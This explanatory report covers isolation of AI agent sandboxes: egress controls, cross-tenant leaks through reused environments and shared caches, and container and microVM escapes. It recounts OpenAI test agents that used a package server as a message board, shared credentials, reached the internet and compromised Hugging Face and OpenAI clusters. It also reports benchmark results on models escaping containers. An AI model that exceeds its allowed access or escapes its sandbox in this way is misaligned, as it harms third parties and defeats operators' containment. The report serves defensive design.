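That login also let agents leave files on the server. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent in another environment might have a copy, and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found notes like this one and began leaving their own, without having to exploit a flaw. The containers were separate, but the agents now had shared storage, which they later used to pass each other credentials and working methods. On a commercial service, those agents might have belonged to different customers.

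OpenAI had some warning from an alert on 27 June, which led its responders to an ExploitGym run where agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 4 July, Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI rebuilt it, took the shared login away from new workloads and restricted the requests agents could make. On 8 July, agents were leaving notes again, this time in folder names.

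The agents then exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it connect to the internet for them. Once online, they found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, so they didn't need to find any in the sandbox.

Using these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for its live service. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together) and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Most of this happened between 11 and 13 July. Separately, on 19 July, agents took administrative control of a cluster in OpenAI's research environment, which set off the alert that led to a full response. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

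The agents attacked the package server in large part because they had tasks they couldn't finish. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Ordinary agents are probably much less likely to attack infrastructure. In OpenAI's later experiments, the model's tendency to do so during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. However, the route through Artifactory would still have been open.

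On 20 July, OpenAI began its repairs by blocking the test, denying all outgoing traffic from research workloads and cutting off their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. It also required every research workload to run in a microVM.

The permanent design restores some access. OpenAI is limiting outgoing traffic to a short list of approved destinations and closing indirect routes through shared services. High-risk code is not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another machine, although some workflows can use a service that holds cached pages. Two independent sets of network controls also contain this code, one at the sandbox and one around the whole cluster, so that a failure in one doesn't give the code internet access.

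### What each remedy costs

An operator can avoid most of these problems by giving the code no network access, not even name lookup. For the sales question, the harness could export the table to a file, copy it into the sandbox and let the program run offline. But the program then couldn't install a missing package, fetch newer figures or do research online.

An operator who removes network access should also supply the files that the task needs, and let the agent report if it can't finish. On 8 May, before the first note appeared on Artifactory, OpenAI gave an agent without internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent tried to break through Artifactory to get them.

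If the code has to install packages, a read-only mirror is safer than a general package server. Agents can download from it, but only a separate, trusted process can add or change anything. This restriction would have removed the easiest way for OpenAI's agents to leave notes. The safest kind of mirror holds only packages that someone approved in advance and never fetches new ones at an agent's request. This slows developers down, because an agent that needs an unusual library has to stop until someone adds it. The mirror also needs regular updates, or agents will keep installing old versions with known flaws.

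When a task needs an outside service, the proxy can check identity and operation as well as destination, as a credential broker should. Cowork's repair checks identity. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* gives a sample rule that limits a private network's connection to S3 to one operation, reading objects from one named bucket. Such a rule matters because S3 holds many customers' data. Gebala points out that code in AgentCore's sandbox mode might still copy data to an attacker's bucket if its role permitted that, although he didn't test it.

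These checks take more work to maintain than a list of names, because someone has to keep the rules for each service up to date. They will also block some legitimate requests. For example, if a developer wants Cowork to test an application with a second Anthropic key, the proxy would presumably reject the key.

The operator can configure the DNS resolver to answer only for approved domains. If all traffic goes through a proxy, the proxy can check the allowlist and then look up the name, so the sandbox needs no resolver. Either way, a program that needs a new service will fail until someone approves the service's domain, and the error may look like an ordinary network fault.

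Setting up the private network can take some effort. Gebala's first attempts to run code in VPC mode timed out because a firewall rule was missing. AWS warns that sessions may start more slowly in this mode.

The proxy or mirror needs its own limits, because harmful code will attack it if it has access that the code lacks. Anthropic's custom proxy and Artifactory both failed, possibly because both took requests from untrusted code and could reach places that the code couldn't. Anthropic concludes that the parts a company builds itself are often the weakest, because its proxy failed while the virtual machine software and other widely used isolation tools across its products held up. But that doesn't explain why Artifactory, another company's product, also failed.

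The operator should therefore assume that harmful code may take over the proxy, and restrict the proxy much like the sandbox. The proxy should have its own short list of destinations and only the credentials it needs, and it should not be able to change the firewall around it. A second firewall, which neither the sandbox nor the proxy can alter, should enforce the same limits.

With two layers, engineers must approve a new destination in two places, and they have more places to check when a download fails. Agents also lose some access to current information. OpenAI now permits its research workloads to fetch live pages only case by case, so many will have to use cached copies that may be out of date.

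## How does one customer's data end up in another customer's sandbox?

A sandbox with no network access can still leak data if its operator reuses the sandbox for another customer. Suppose the analytics supplier runs a task for one retailer and then uses the same sandbox for a competitor's task. If the first retailer's sales table is still there, the competitor's agent can read it without a network connection or a stolen key.

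### Why services reuse environments

Before a new environment can do any work for the analyst, the service has to create a container or microVM, load the programming language and its libraries, and run the supplier's set-up code. Engineers call this delay a cold start. An environment that has just finished a task is already set up, so giving it another task, known as warm reuse, saves time and money.

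AWS's Lambda service runs a function (a piece of code the supplier uploads) whenever a request arrives. If the function has an idle environment, Lambda uses it. Otherwise, Lambda starts a new one. AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* explains that a single process in the environment handles one request after another, and that data can stay there for hours.

AWS never reuses an environment for a different AWS customer, or even for a different version of the same function. But the AWS customer here is the supplier, and its forty retailers all use the same function, so Lambda treats them as one customer and can reuse an environment across them. Each environment runs in a microVM, but even perfect kernel isolation can't separate two retailers whose tasks run in the same microVM.

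### A leak in two requests

Suppose the supplier's function keeps the sales table in a global variable, which lasts as long as the process does. To save time, the function loads a table only if the variable is empty.

1. Retailer A asks which region shrank most. The variable is empty, so the function loads A's table and answers the question. The process stays alive with A's table in its memory.
2. Retailer B asks the same question, and Lambda sends the request to the same environment. The variable already holds a table, so the function skips the loading step and works out the answer from A's sales. B receives A's figures.

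This happened without an attack, and the function reported no error. The mistake is easy to miss in testing, because the function always returns the right answer when the test includes only one retailer.

A temporary file can cause the same leak. If A's program saves the table in the temporary folder, B's agent may look there for its own data, find two tables and analyse both. An open Python session exposes more. Some agent services keep one running between tool calls so the agent doesn't have to reload its data. If the harness then connects B's agent to A's session, B's programs can read every variable A's programs created.

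In its launch post for a newer Lambda feature, AWS notes that developers may also cache the location of a tenant's database. If a request from tenant B uses the cached location of tenant A's database, and the function's permissions cover both databases, B could query A's live data.

Retailer A can also leave something behind that changes B's results. For example, A's code could replace the library function that adds up a column with one that gives slightly wrong totals, so B would get a wrong answer even though its program and data were correct. The replacement could also keep a copy of every table it receives. A could also change B's results by accident. Its agent might install an older version of a library to get its own program working, and B's program would then run on the older version too. AWS advises against keeping anything security-sensitive in the environment, because it may change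 between requests.

### Lambda's tenant isolation mode

Until late 2025, a supplier on Lambda had two main ways to keep its tenants apart. It could create a separate function for each tenant, which is secure but means maintaining hundreds or thousands of copies. Or it could share one function and write code to clean up after every request, which works only if no developer forgets a step. AWS's *re:Invent 2025*, a write-up of a conference session, reports AWS architect Anton Aleksandrov's view that documentation and best practices cannot replace a boundary the platform enforces. This seems especially true of agent code, because the developers don't know in advance what it will write or where.

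In November 2025, AWS added a tenant isolation mode to Lambda. The supplier sends a tenant ID with each request, and Lambda runs it in either a new environment or one that has served only that tenant. If the ID is missing, the request fails.

| | Ordinary reuse | Tenant isolation mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who may share an environment | All tenants of the function | Requests with the same tenant ID |
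| Who might find leftover data | Any later tenant | Later requests from the same tenant |
| Cold starts | Fewer | More, especially for tenants who send few requests |
| Charge | Standard price | Standard price plus a fee for each new environment |
| Function's permissions | One role for all tenants | One role for all tenants |

The supplier can turn the mode on only when creating a function, and according to AWS's *Tenant isolation*, it doesn't work with provisioned concurrency or SnapStart, two Lambda features that shorten cold starts. For every 1,000 requests that a function may handle at once, Lambda allows 2,500 isolated environments, including idle ones. Lambda doesn't limit the number of tenants, but a service with 100,000 occasional users and a limit of 1,000 simultaneous requests couldn't keep an environment warm for each user. Many of their requests would start cold, and each new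 environment would add a fee that depends on its memory and processor type.

The shared role is a more serious limitation. Lambda gives every tenant's environment the permissions of the function's execution role. If that role can read all forty retailers' storage, harmful code in B's environment can fetch A's files from the storage service. AWS suggests checking the user's login, then giving the function short-lived credentials that reach only that tenant's data. The function still has its execution role, so the supplier also has to remove that role's access to tenant data. Otherwise harmful code can use the role's credentials instead of the narrower ones.

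The mode also doesn't separate requests that share a tenant ID. If the supplier uses one ID for each retailer, a junior analyst's task could read payroll figures left behind by a finance director's task. The supplier should therefore assign a separate ID to each group whose data must be kept apart, which may mean one for each user.

### Who decides which sandbox a request reaches

Separate environments protect tenants only if each request goes to the right one. Lambda accepts whatever tenant ID the supplier's application sends, so the application shouldn't copy the ID from a web address or header that a customer can change. AWS's conference example verifies a signed login token, then takes the tenant ID from it.

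Cloudflare's sandboxes have names, and a program that asks for the same name again reaches the same sandbox with its files. Cloudflare warns that the name doesn't show who sent the request. If an application names sandboxes "retailer-1", "retailer-2" and so on, and reads the name from the web address, anyone can change the number and open another retailer's sandbox. Cloudflare's rule is to authenticate the caller first and then derive the name from that identity, so the application can ignore any name the caller supplies. Cloudflare says the examples in its how-to guides read the name from the web address to keep the code short, so a developer who copies one needs to change that part.

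A long random sandbox name is harder to guess, but someone may still find it in a log or a shared link, and an application may accidentally reuse it for another customer. Restoring one user's snapshot for another user also exposes all the files in it. Separate Linux accounts don't protect two users who share a Cloudflare sandbox, because every process there has root privileges and can read the other user's files.

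*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested a language-model server that can save the state of a conversation and restore it later. The server checked that each client had a valid API key, but not that the client owned the conversation it asked for. In all 200 trials, one client could restore the conversation of another client with a separate key, and in 126 of them the model then repeated a secret from that conversation. The 200 successful restores are the better measure of the flaw, because the private state had reached the wrong client before the model generated any text.

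An agent can also request another session's data. Vulners' *CVE-2026-32918* describes a flaw in the agent OpenClaw that let a helper agent inside a sandbox read or change another session's data by supplying that session's key. The key identified the session, but the software also treated it as proof of permission.

### Shared caches, volumes and memory

Giving each retailer a new sandbox doesn't fully separate them if the sandboxes share storage. For example, a package cache keeps downloaded libraries so later tasks can install them quickly. If sandboxes can write to it, one tenant's code can replace a library that another tenant will install. Code in different sandboxes can also pass messages through the cache, as OpenAI's test agents did. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that Check Point Research found a similar channel between ChatGPT accounts,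 through an internal service that OpenAI has since shut down. A shared cache, like a package mirror, should be read-only for sandboxes.

If the supplier mounts a storage volume containing forty tenants' folders in every sandbox and tells each agent which folder to use, any program in a sandbox can open the other thirty-nine. The supplier should mount only each tenant's folder in that tenant's sandbox. Lambda's tenant isolation mode separates only the memory and disk of each environment, so files on an outside volume need their own access rules.

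Many agents also search a vector store, a database that represents passages of text as lists of numbers so that agents can search them by meaning. If the store holds every tenant's documents, the closest match to tenant B's question may be one of tenant A's contracts. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), adds that a tenant might deliberately write a query that closely matches another tenant's data.

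*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues with synthetic users, in which a search of pooled memories returned other users' entries. Any one of three changes could block the leak: splitting the store by user, filtering the search by owner, or checking who owned the results before the agent saw them. A split store is probably the safest choice for an agent service, because a developer can forget to add a filter to one query. Trusted code outside the sandbox has to apply whichever method the supplier chooses, since harmful code inside it would skip the step.

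Agent memory is harder to divide because some of its value comes from sharing. An agent that learns how to read an awkward type of sales file while working for A could save B a lot of time. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a system that shares such experience between users while keeping their personal preferences separate, and its ethics statement calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. But it may be hard to tell a general lesson from a private fact. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an agent that serves a research group and records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared playbook. The methods hint at her unpublished work, and the agent may reveal it when a colleague asks what the group is doing. A supplier whose customers compete with each other would be wise to have a person review anything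 that moves from one tenant's memory into shared memory.

Shared memory and files can also influence later agents. In experiments described in the survey, Men and colleagues used prompts to give agents harmful goals. The agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. So even after A's sales table is deleted from a shared folder, B's agent might follow a note that A's agent left there.

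The server that runs the model may also have a shared cache. To avoid processing the same text twice, many servers keep their intermediate results and reuse them when another request starts with the same words. A matching request gets a faster response, so a tenant can tell from the timing that someone has already sent that text. *Systematization of Knowledge* reports an experiment that used such a cache to recover large parts of other users' queries. Its recommendations include turning off cache sharing between users, although the server then has to repeat some work.

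### Failures in AI services

Early studies of ChatGPT found weak separation between sessions belonging to the same user. *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) describes a test in which a user uploaded a secret file, deleted the session and opened a new one. The file was still there, even when the user switched to another device. Other users could not see it, but the user might later ask for a merged copy of "all files" and share the result without knowing that it contained the secret.

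GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people build with their own instructions and files. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that when one user opened several GPTs at around the same time, they all ran in the same container, and the last one opened could read the others' files. An attacker could therefore build a GPT, open it after several others and collect the files that their builders had supplied.

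These tests are more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's isolation today. A later study, *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025), found a different problem, which a fresh sandbox for every user wouldn't have prevented. When the builder of a GPT turned on Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's tool for running code, the service copied the builder's files into every sandbox where a user's code ran. The researchers tested 450 randomly chosen GPTs that had such files. They could extract files from 95.95% of those with Code Interpreter turned on, and from none of those with it turned off.

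A flaw in the official TypeScript toolkit for MCP (2026) came from reusing a connection object, the part of a server that tracks which client made each request. MCP clients number their messages by counting up, so two clients often use the same numbers. According to the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536*, a server that used one object for several clients could confuse two messages with the same number and send one client's answer to the other. The advisory describes this as most common in "stateless" deployments.

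OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10 and lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected. PolicyLayer's *MCP TypeScript SDK* explains that the corrected version, 1.26.0, reports an error as soon as a program tries to reuse the object. Some servers will stop working after the update until their developers change them, but that is much better than sending one customer's data to another.

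*Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* (The Hacker News, July 2026) reported a critical flaw in Writer, an AI platform for businesses. Sand Security, which found the flaw, said an outsider with no access could have taken over any organization on the platform after one click by a victim. Writer has fixed it. Cloudflare's guide explains that if an application shows a web page from a sandbox under the application's own address, the page can use the visitor's login to that application. Cloudflare recommends showing previews on a separate domain used only for previews.

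In none of these cases did an agent find files left over from another customer's task in a reused sandbox, which is the danger AWS describes. Large services may already avoid it. Such leaks are also hard to notice, since the customer whose data leaks sees nothing unusual and the one who receives it may see only some odd figures. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests periodically planting a unique, made-up string in one tenant's context and searching other tenants' outputs for it. This would catch a leak that copies the string, but not one where the leaked data only changes a total.

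### One tenant for the life of the environment

The most dependable remedy is never to reuse one tenant's environment for another. The supplier can then protect B without knowing everything that A's code left behind. Cleanup after a task still matters for other reasons, but B's safety no longer depends on it.

To keep one tenant's data out of another's sandbox, the harness can give each sandbox a permanent owner. A new sandbox has none. When a task arrives, the harness records the tenant as the owner before any of the tenant's files or code go in, and from then on it refuses requests from anyone else. It must check that the sandbox has no owner and record the new one in a single step, so that two tenants can't claim the same sandbox at once. If the harness crashes while assigning a sandbox, it should treat that sandbox as used and destroy it. Any snapshot of the sandbox belongs to the same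 owner.

Lambda's tenant isolation mode follows this rule while still reusing environments for the same tenant. A stricter version gives each session or task its own sandbox. Zhou and colleagues describe cloud agents like Codex as working this way, with a separate copy of the files for each task so that one run can't contaminate another. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a temporary sandbox for each session. Starting fresh protects a tenant from its own earlier mistakes, such as the outdated library, but the agent has to reload its data and packages each time.

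### Keeping start-up fast

A supplier can prepare a pool of unused sandboxes so that it can follow the rule without making every customer wait for a cold start. Each sandbox has the operating system, Python and common libraries ready, but no tenant's data or keys. When a task arrives, the harness assigns a sandbox from the pool to the tenant and starts preparing a replacement. After the task or session, it destroys the sandbox instead of returning it to the pool. Podala Narasimha notes that Agent Sandbox, a project for the container management system Kubernetes, supports such pools, and that a sandbox for every session is practical only if the service can supply one quickly.

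The supplier pays for sandboxes that are waiting to be used. If two tasks start every second and a sandbox takes ten seconds to prepare, about twenty will be in preparation at any time, and the supplier needs some more ready for busy moments. If the pool runs out, the harness should make the next customer wait rather than give them a used sandbox, which would bring back the leak when the service is busiest.

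Restoring a snapshot is the main way to start a microVM faster. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on serving snapshots to microVMs, explains that every microVM needs its own kernel objects and virtual devices, so a service can't create one just by sharing the memory of a running process. To make a snapshot, the service starts one microVM, loads everything the tasks have in common, and saves its memory and disk. New microVMs then continue from that point.

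AWS used this method in Lambda MicroVMs, which it launched in June 2026. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes a service that gives each user or session a separate microVM, which starts from a snapshot and can keep its memory and files for up to eight hours. If the user steps away, the service can suspend the microVM and resume it later. The supplier can therefore quickly start a separate environment for each user, which Lambda's tenant isolation mode doesn't let it do with SnapStart.

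### Why copies need new random values

MicroVMs that start from the same memory snapshot are identical at first, including values that should be unique to each one. Most programs get random numbers from a generator, which calculates a sequence from a starting value called a seed. If the snapshot includes a generator that is already seeded, every copy can produce the same sequence.

Suppose the analytics service makes a random password for each retailer's report. If two copies use the same random number generator state, retailer A's password may also open retailer B's report. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, points out that many systems also use random values as database keys and request IDs. If A's and B's tasks give their results the same ID, one result might overwrite the other, or B might receive A's result. These problems can occur even when the retailers are in separate microVMs.

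Updating the operating system fixes only part of this. *#snapsafe* (Chalios, 2022) explains that Linux can detect that its virtual machine has been cloned and reseed the kernel's random number generator. Other generators, and IDs that programs have already created, stay the same in every copy. A Python session that was running when the service took the snapshot may therefore keep using its old generator state.

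AWS's *Working with snapshots* tells developers to create IDs, secrets and random values after each microVM starts. Lambda can run the developer's code at that point to replace any such values already in the snapshot. For secrets, programs should use a cryptographic generator that draws on the operating system's random source. Programs that use OpenSSL, a common encryption library, need a version that AWS has modified to work with snapshots.

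If the snapshot's memory held an access token or a customer's table, every copy would hold it too. The supplier should therefore take the shared snapshot before any customer's data or credentials enter the microVM, and add a customer's data and credentials to a new copy only after the harness has assigned that copy to the customer.

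## How strong is a container as a security boundary?

Separate environments protect tenants from each other only if code can't get out of them. If the analytics supplier runs forty retailers' containers on one machine, code that escapes from one container and takes control of the host can reach the data and credentials of all forty. The risk depends on the settings the supplier chose, the software that starts the containers, and the kernel they share.

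### How Linux makes a container

A Linux container is built from several separate kernel restrictions. A program called a container runtime sets them up, then starts the agent's code under them. Docker and most Kubernetes clusters use a runtime called runc.

Namespaces give the container its own view of files, processes and network, so the analyst's program can't refer to a file that belongs to another retailer. With a user namespace, the program can be root (the administrator account, which can normally do anything) inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user. Many operators don't turn on user namespaces, and then root in the container is also root to the kernel, limited only by the other restrictions.

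Control groups limit the resources a process can use. Podala Narasimha's sample configuration for an agent sandbox allows one processor, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary disk space. These limits stop a runaway program from using up resources that other programs need, but they don't restrict what data it can read.

Other restrictions limit what a process can do through the kernel. Linux splits root's powers into capabilities, such as the power to change network settings or to load new code into the kernel, and the runtime can withhold the ones a program doesn't need. Seccomp, Linux's system-call filter, blocks whole types of request to the kernel. Security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux add rules about which files and settings each process may use.

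The kernel enforces all these restrictions and must also handle the program's permitted requests. A filter can block some of the requests that could exploit a flaw in the kernel, but not all of them, because the program needs to make some requests to read the sales table.

### Escapes that the settings allow

Code can sometimes escape a container without exploiting a software flaw. For example, an engineer may start a container in privileged mode, which removes most of its restrictions, because a tool wouldn't work otherwise. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, estimate that a security professional could get out of such a container in under ten minutes. Code can also get out if the container shares the host's process list, lets code load kernel modules, mounts a host folder or has access to Docker's control socket.

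These mistakes are the easiest to fix, because the operator can change a setting without waiting for a patch. Podala Narasimha's sample sandbox runs as an ordinary user with read-only system files, no capabilities and a standard system-call filter. Kubernetes can also enforce a "restricted" standard that rejects privileged containers, so a careless engineer can't start one.

Tight settings also prevent code in a container from exploiting some kernel flaws. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a flaw that an AI system from the security firm XBOW found in little-used networking code. A program could exploit the flaw to become root, but only if it already had the capability to administer the host's network. A container without that capability was therefore safe from the flaw even before developers patched it in July 2026.

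### Why runtime flaws recur

runc has a difficult job. It needs high privileges on the host to set up a container, but an attacker may have supplied some of the files it handles. If those files mislead runc, it can end up using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Researchers found flaws of this general kind in 2019, 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Code in a container could overwrite the runc program on the host, so the attacker's code ran as root when someone next used runc | runc runs from a protected copy of itself |
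| 2024 | runc left a host directory open while starting a container, which gave the container a route to the host's files | Version 1.1.12 closes the directory and checks where the container starts |
| 2025 (three flaws) | Files that changed during start-up could mislead runc into leaving kernel settings open to change, or into writing data to the wrong place | Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 check these files more thoroughly |

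The 2025 repair took more than 20 patches, according to *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), the announcement from one of runc's maintainers. One of the three flaws existed because the fix for another 2019 flaw was incomplete, according to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025). The maintainers knew that such an attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences, but researchers reported the flaw before the maintainers had finished a more thorough fix.

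Switching to another runtime wouldn't necessarily have helped. Sarai calls these mistakes very easy to make, and says two alternatives to runc, youki and crun, had similar ones. The developers of LXC, an older container system, don't treat such escapes as security flaws. Their policy is that a container without a user namespace is fundamentally insecure.

To exploit the 2025 flaws, an attacker had to control how a container started, for example by supplying its image or Dockerfile (the instructions for building an image). The analyst's program couldn't do this if it ran in an image the supplier had prepared. A coding agent that builds images from a stranger's repository is much more exposed.

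Sarai recommends user namespaces against two of the three flaws, because they stop the container's root account from changing kernel settings. He recommends running runc without full privileges against the third, which misdirects runc itself. AppArmor and SELinux were less dependable because the third flaw could also stop runc from applying their rules, so they were not an independent second layer of protection.

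Patches also take time to reach every machine. AWS (2025) planned to include the corrected runc automatically in new tasks on Fargate, its managed container service. Customers who ran containers on their own virtual machines had to install the update or move to a new machine image.

### When the shared kernel is at fault

Even a perfect runtime can't protect a container from a flaw in the kernel it uses, such as Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in 2026. The kernel keeps copies of files in memory to avoid rereading the disk, and all the containers on a host share these copies. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* explains that code in one container could alter the copy of a program that the host or another container uses. The code needed no special capabilities. The file on disk stayed the same, so ordinary checks for altered files would find nothing.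 UCLA lists Kubernetes clusters, build systems and shared notebook services among the places most at risk.

A setting that blocks one flaw can help an attacker reach another. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) describes flaws that ordinary users could reach on systems that let them create user namespaces. Inside a new namespace, a process can gain capabilities it doesn't have outside, which let it reach kernel code that is normally closed to it. The operator can still follow Sarai's advice and have the runtime put the container in a user namespace, then use a system-call filter to stop the agent's code from creating more.

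Operators sometimes leave kernels unpatched for years. CSA Singapore's *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026), a government alert from June, reports that attackers were escaping from containers through a control-group flaw that Linux developers had fixed in 2022. One reason for the delay is that a normal kernel update takes effect only when the machine reboots, which interrupts every task on it.

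Some security companies now argue that containers are no longer a security boundary. One of them, Depthfirst, cites the 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published between the start of 2026 and its autumn report, according to Cybernews. This figure exaggerates the danger, because kernel developers give a vulnerability number to almost any bug that might affect security, including many that a container can't reach. But an attacker needs only one that works, and AI tools seem to make such flaws easier to find in code that human reviewers had largely ignored.

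### How SandboxEscapeBench works

Marchand and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether AI models can exploit these weaknesses. They give a model a command line inside a container, usually with root privileges there and an internet connection, and ask it to read a file on the host. They tell the model that it is in a container and has to escape, but not which weakness the container has. Nobody monitors the attempt, so the model doesn't have to avoid detection.

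The benchmark has 18 scenarios in three layers:

- Four involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. In one, the container has a Kubernetes account that can create privileged containers.
- Eight involve the runtime and its settings. Six of these are unsafe settings, and the other two are the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024.
- Six involve the kernel. Five are known flaws, including the one in the Singapore alert, and one is a container that shares the host's list of processes.

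The "host" in each scenario is a virtual machine that contains the target file, so a model that escapes from the container is still separated from the computer running the test. The researchers placed no known flaws in this outer layer.

An expert rated the difficulty of each scenario from 1 to 5, based on how long a professional would need. The easiest take less than ten minutes, and the hardest take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the scenarios independently and mostly agreed.

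### How often the models escaped

The researchers first tested nine models, with five attempts at each scenario and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. At difficulty 3, which includes both runc flaws, each escaped 40% of the time. Neither escaped at difficulty 4 or 5, so almost all their attempts at difficulty 1 and 2 must have succeeded. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping in 18% of attempts and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

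GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. In about 92% of its failures, it stopped before running out of tokens, and it often requested proof that the test was authorized. So its score probably understates how well it could attack a container if it continued.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost about a dollar. An operator can't conclude much from a few failed attempts, because an attacker could cheaply give the model more tokens or run it again.

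In another test, telling the models which weakness to look for roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard scenarios when its budget was large enough, but helped GPT-5 little. Finding the flaw is therefore a large part of the work for some models, and a public description of a new flaw could help them until operators install the patch.

Later models did much better. Within two months of publishing the first results, the researchers tested five of them with a limit of 100 million tokens, forty times the first group's limit. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario and failed in only 14 of its 90 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in 30 to 32. Because the token limit also changed, the comparison doesn't show how much the models themselves improved. Even so, SandboxEscapeBench is now too easy to measure further progress by the strongest models.

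In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the model's own attacks had damaged the sandbox so that it stopped working. The five later models had 75 failed attempts with this kind of damage. In 18 of them, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel. On a shared host, even a failed escape could therefore interrupt every tenant's work by crashing the machine.

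The researchers deliberately put every weakness in the benchmark, so its success rates don't measure the chance that an agent will escape from a patched and carefully configured container. They also instructed the models to escape and told them they were helping an ethical security company. The analyst's agent has no reason to attack the host unless an injection or a blocked task gives it one. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every successful escape in the first round used a weakness that was already public. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence about how well models find new flaws in a patched system.

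But the planted weaknesses are realistic, as the Singapore alert shows. During development, models also found four routes that the researchers had left open by accident, including the virtual machine's well-known default login and an easier flaw in the same old kernel. Isolation specialists left these gaps in their own test, so an ordinary team in a hurry is likely to leave similar ones.

### Putting another kernel in between

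An operator can rely less on the host's kernel by running the code on a separate one. Marchand and colleagues observe that large AI providers typically do this, while much open-source and local agent software still uses standard Docker containers.

A user-space kernel such as gVisor answers most of a program's system calls itself and makes far fewer calls to the host kernel. To escape, code would normally have to take over gVisor and then find a flaw in the small part of the host kernel that gVisor can reach. Podala Narasimha notes that programs that make many system calls run more slowly because of this. A program that adds up a table already in memory will hardly slow down, but one that opens thousands of small files might slow down a lot. gVisor also has to imitate Linux, so a program that depends on an unusual Linux feature may not run.

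A microVM has its own kernel, and the host kernel's virtualization code (KVM on Linux) uses processor features to keep the two kernels apart. A separate program, such as Amazon's Firecracker, creates the microVM and gives it simulated devices like a disk and a network card. Kata Containers packages this approach for Kubernetes, so a team can keep its container images and tools but run each group of containers in a small virtual machine.

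The hosting company E2B says this design protected its customers from Copy Fail, because each sandbox has its own kernel and its own in-memory copies of files. E2B has an interest in saying so, but its reasoning is sound for this flaw. Harmful code could still have become root inside its own microVM, but the file copies it altered would have stayed there.

A test by another vendor supports the same conclusion, although it is weaker evidence. Edera sells containers with stronger isolation, and its *Container Escape Benchmark* reports its own product's results on the SandboxEscapeBench scenarios. Edera ran 14 of them on a live system. It judged the other four on paper because its product didn't have the vulnerable kernel or runtime. Removing the vulnerable part does defend against those flaws, but the exercise couldn't reveal new flaws in the software that Edera uses instead.

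### MicroVMs can fail too

Two discoveries in 2026 showed that code can escape from a virtual machine. One was Januscape, a flaw in KVM that had gone unnoticed since 2010. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* reports that most standard set-ups don't use the faulty code. The flaw mainly matters on hosts that allow nested virtualization (running one virtual machine inside another). A patch is available.

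The security researcher Paulos Yibelo found the second flaw, PwnEscape, during a challenge in which the cloud company Vercel invited people to break its agent sandbox. Vercel runs a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* quotes Vercel as saying that "the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary". Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reported that Vercel confirmed the flaw and paid the maximum reward of $50,000.

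The bug was in the host kernel's ordinary networking code, although early reports blamed KVM. A microVM's network traffic has to pass through the host, and a guest could alter part of a packet after the host had checked it. Isolating the microVM's processor and memory didn't help, because the host itself mishandled what the microVM sent.

Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* reports that in tests on Vercel's live service, Yibelo could read about 32 bytes of the host's memory per packet. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes a later demonstration that gained root control of a host. For that demonstration, however, Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as root and without the jailer, a companion program that removes Firecracker's privileges and confines it. The jailer would have limited what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker.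 AWS said its own EC2, Lambda and Fargate services weren't affected.

Yibelo's team used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reasoning and spent less than $700 on model use. That figure excludes the time of skilled researchers, but it suggests that the price of model use won't deter many attackers.

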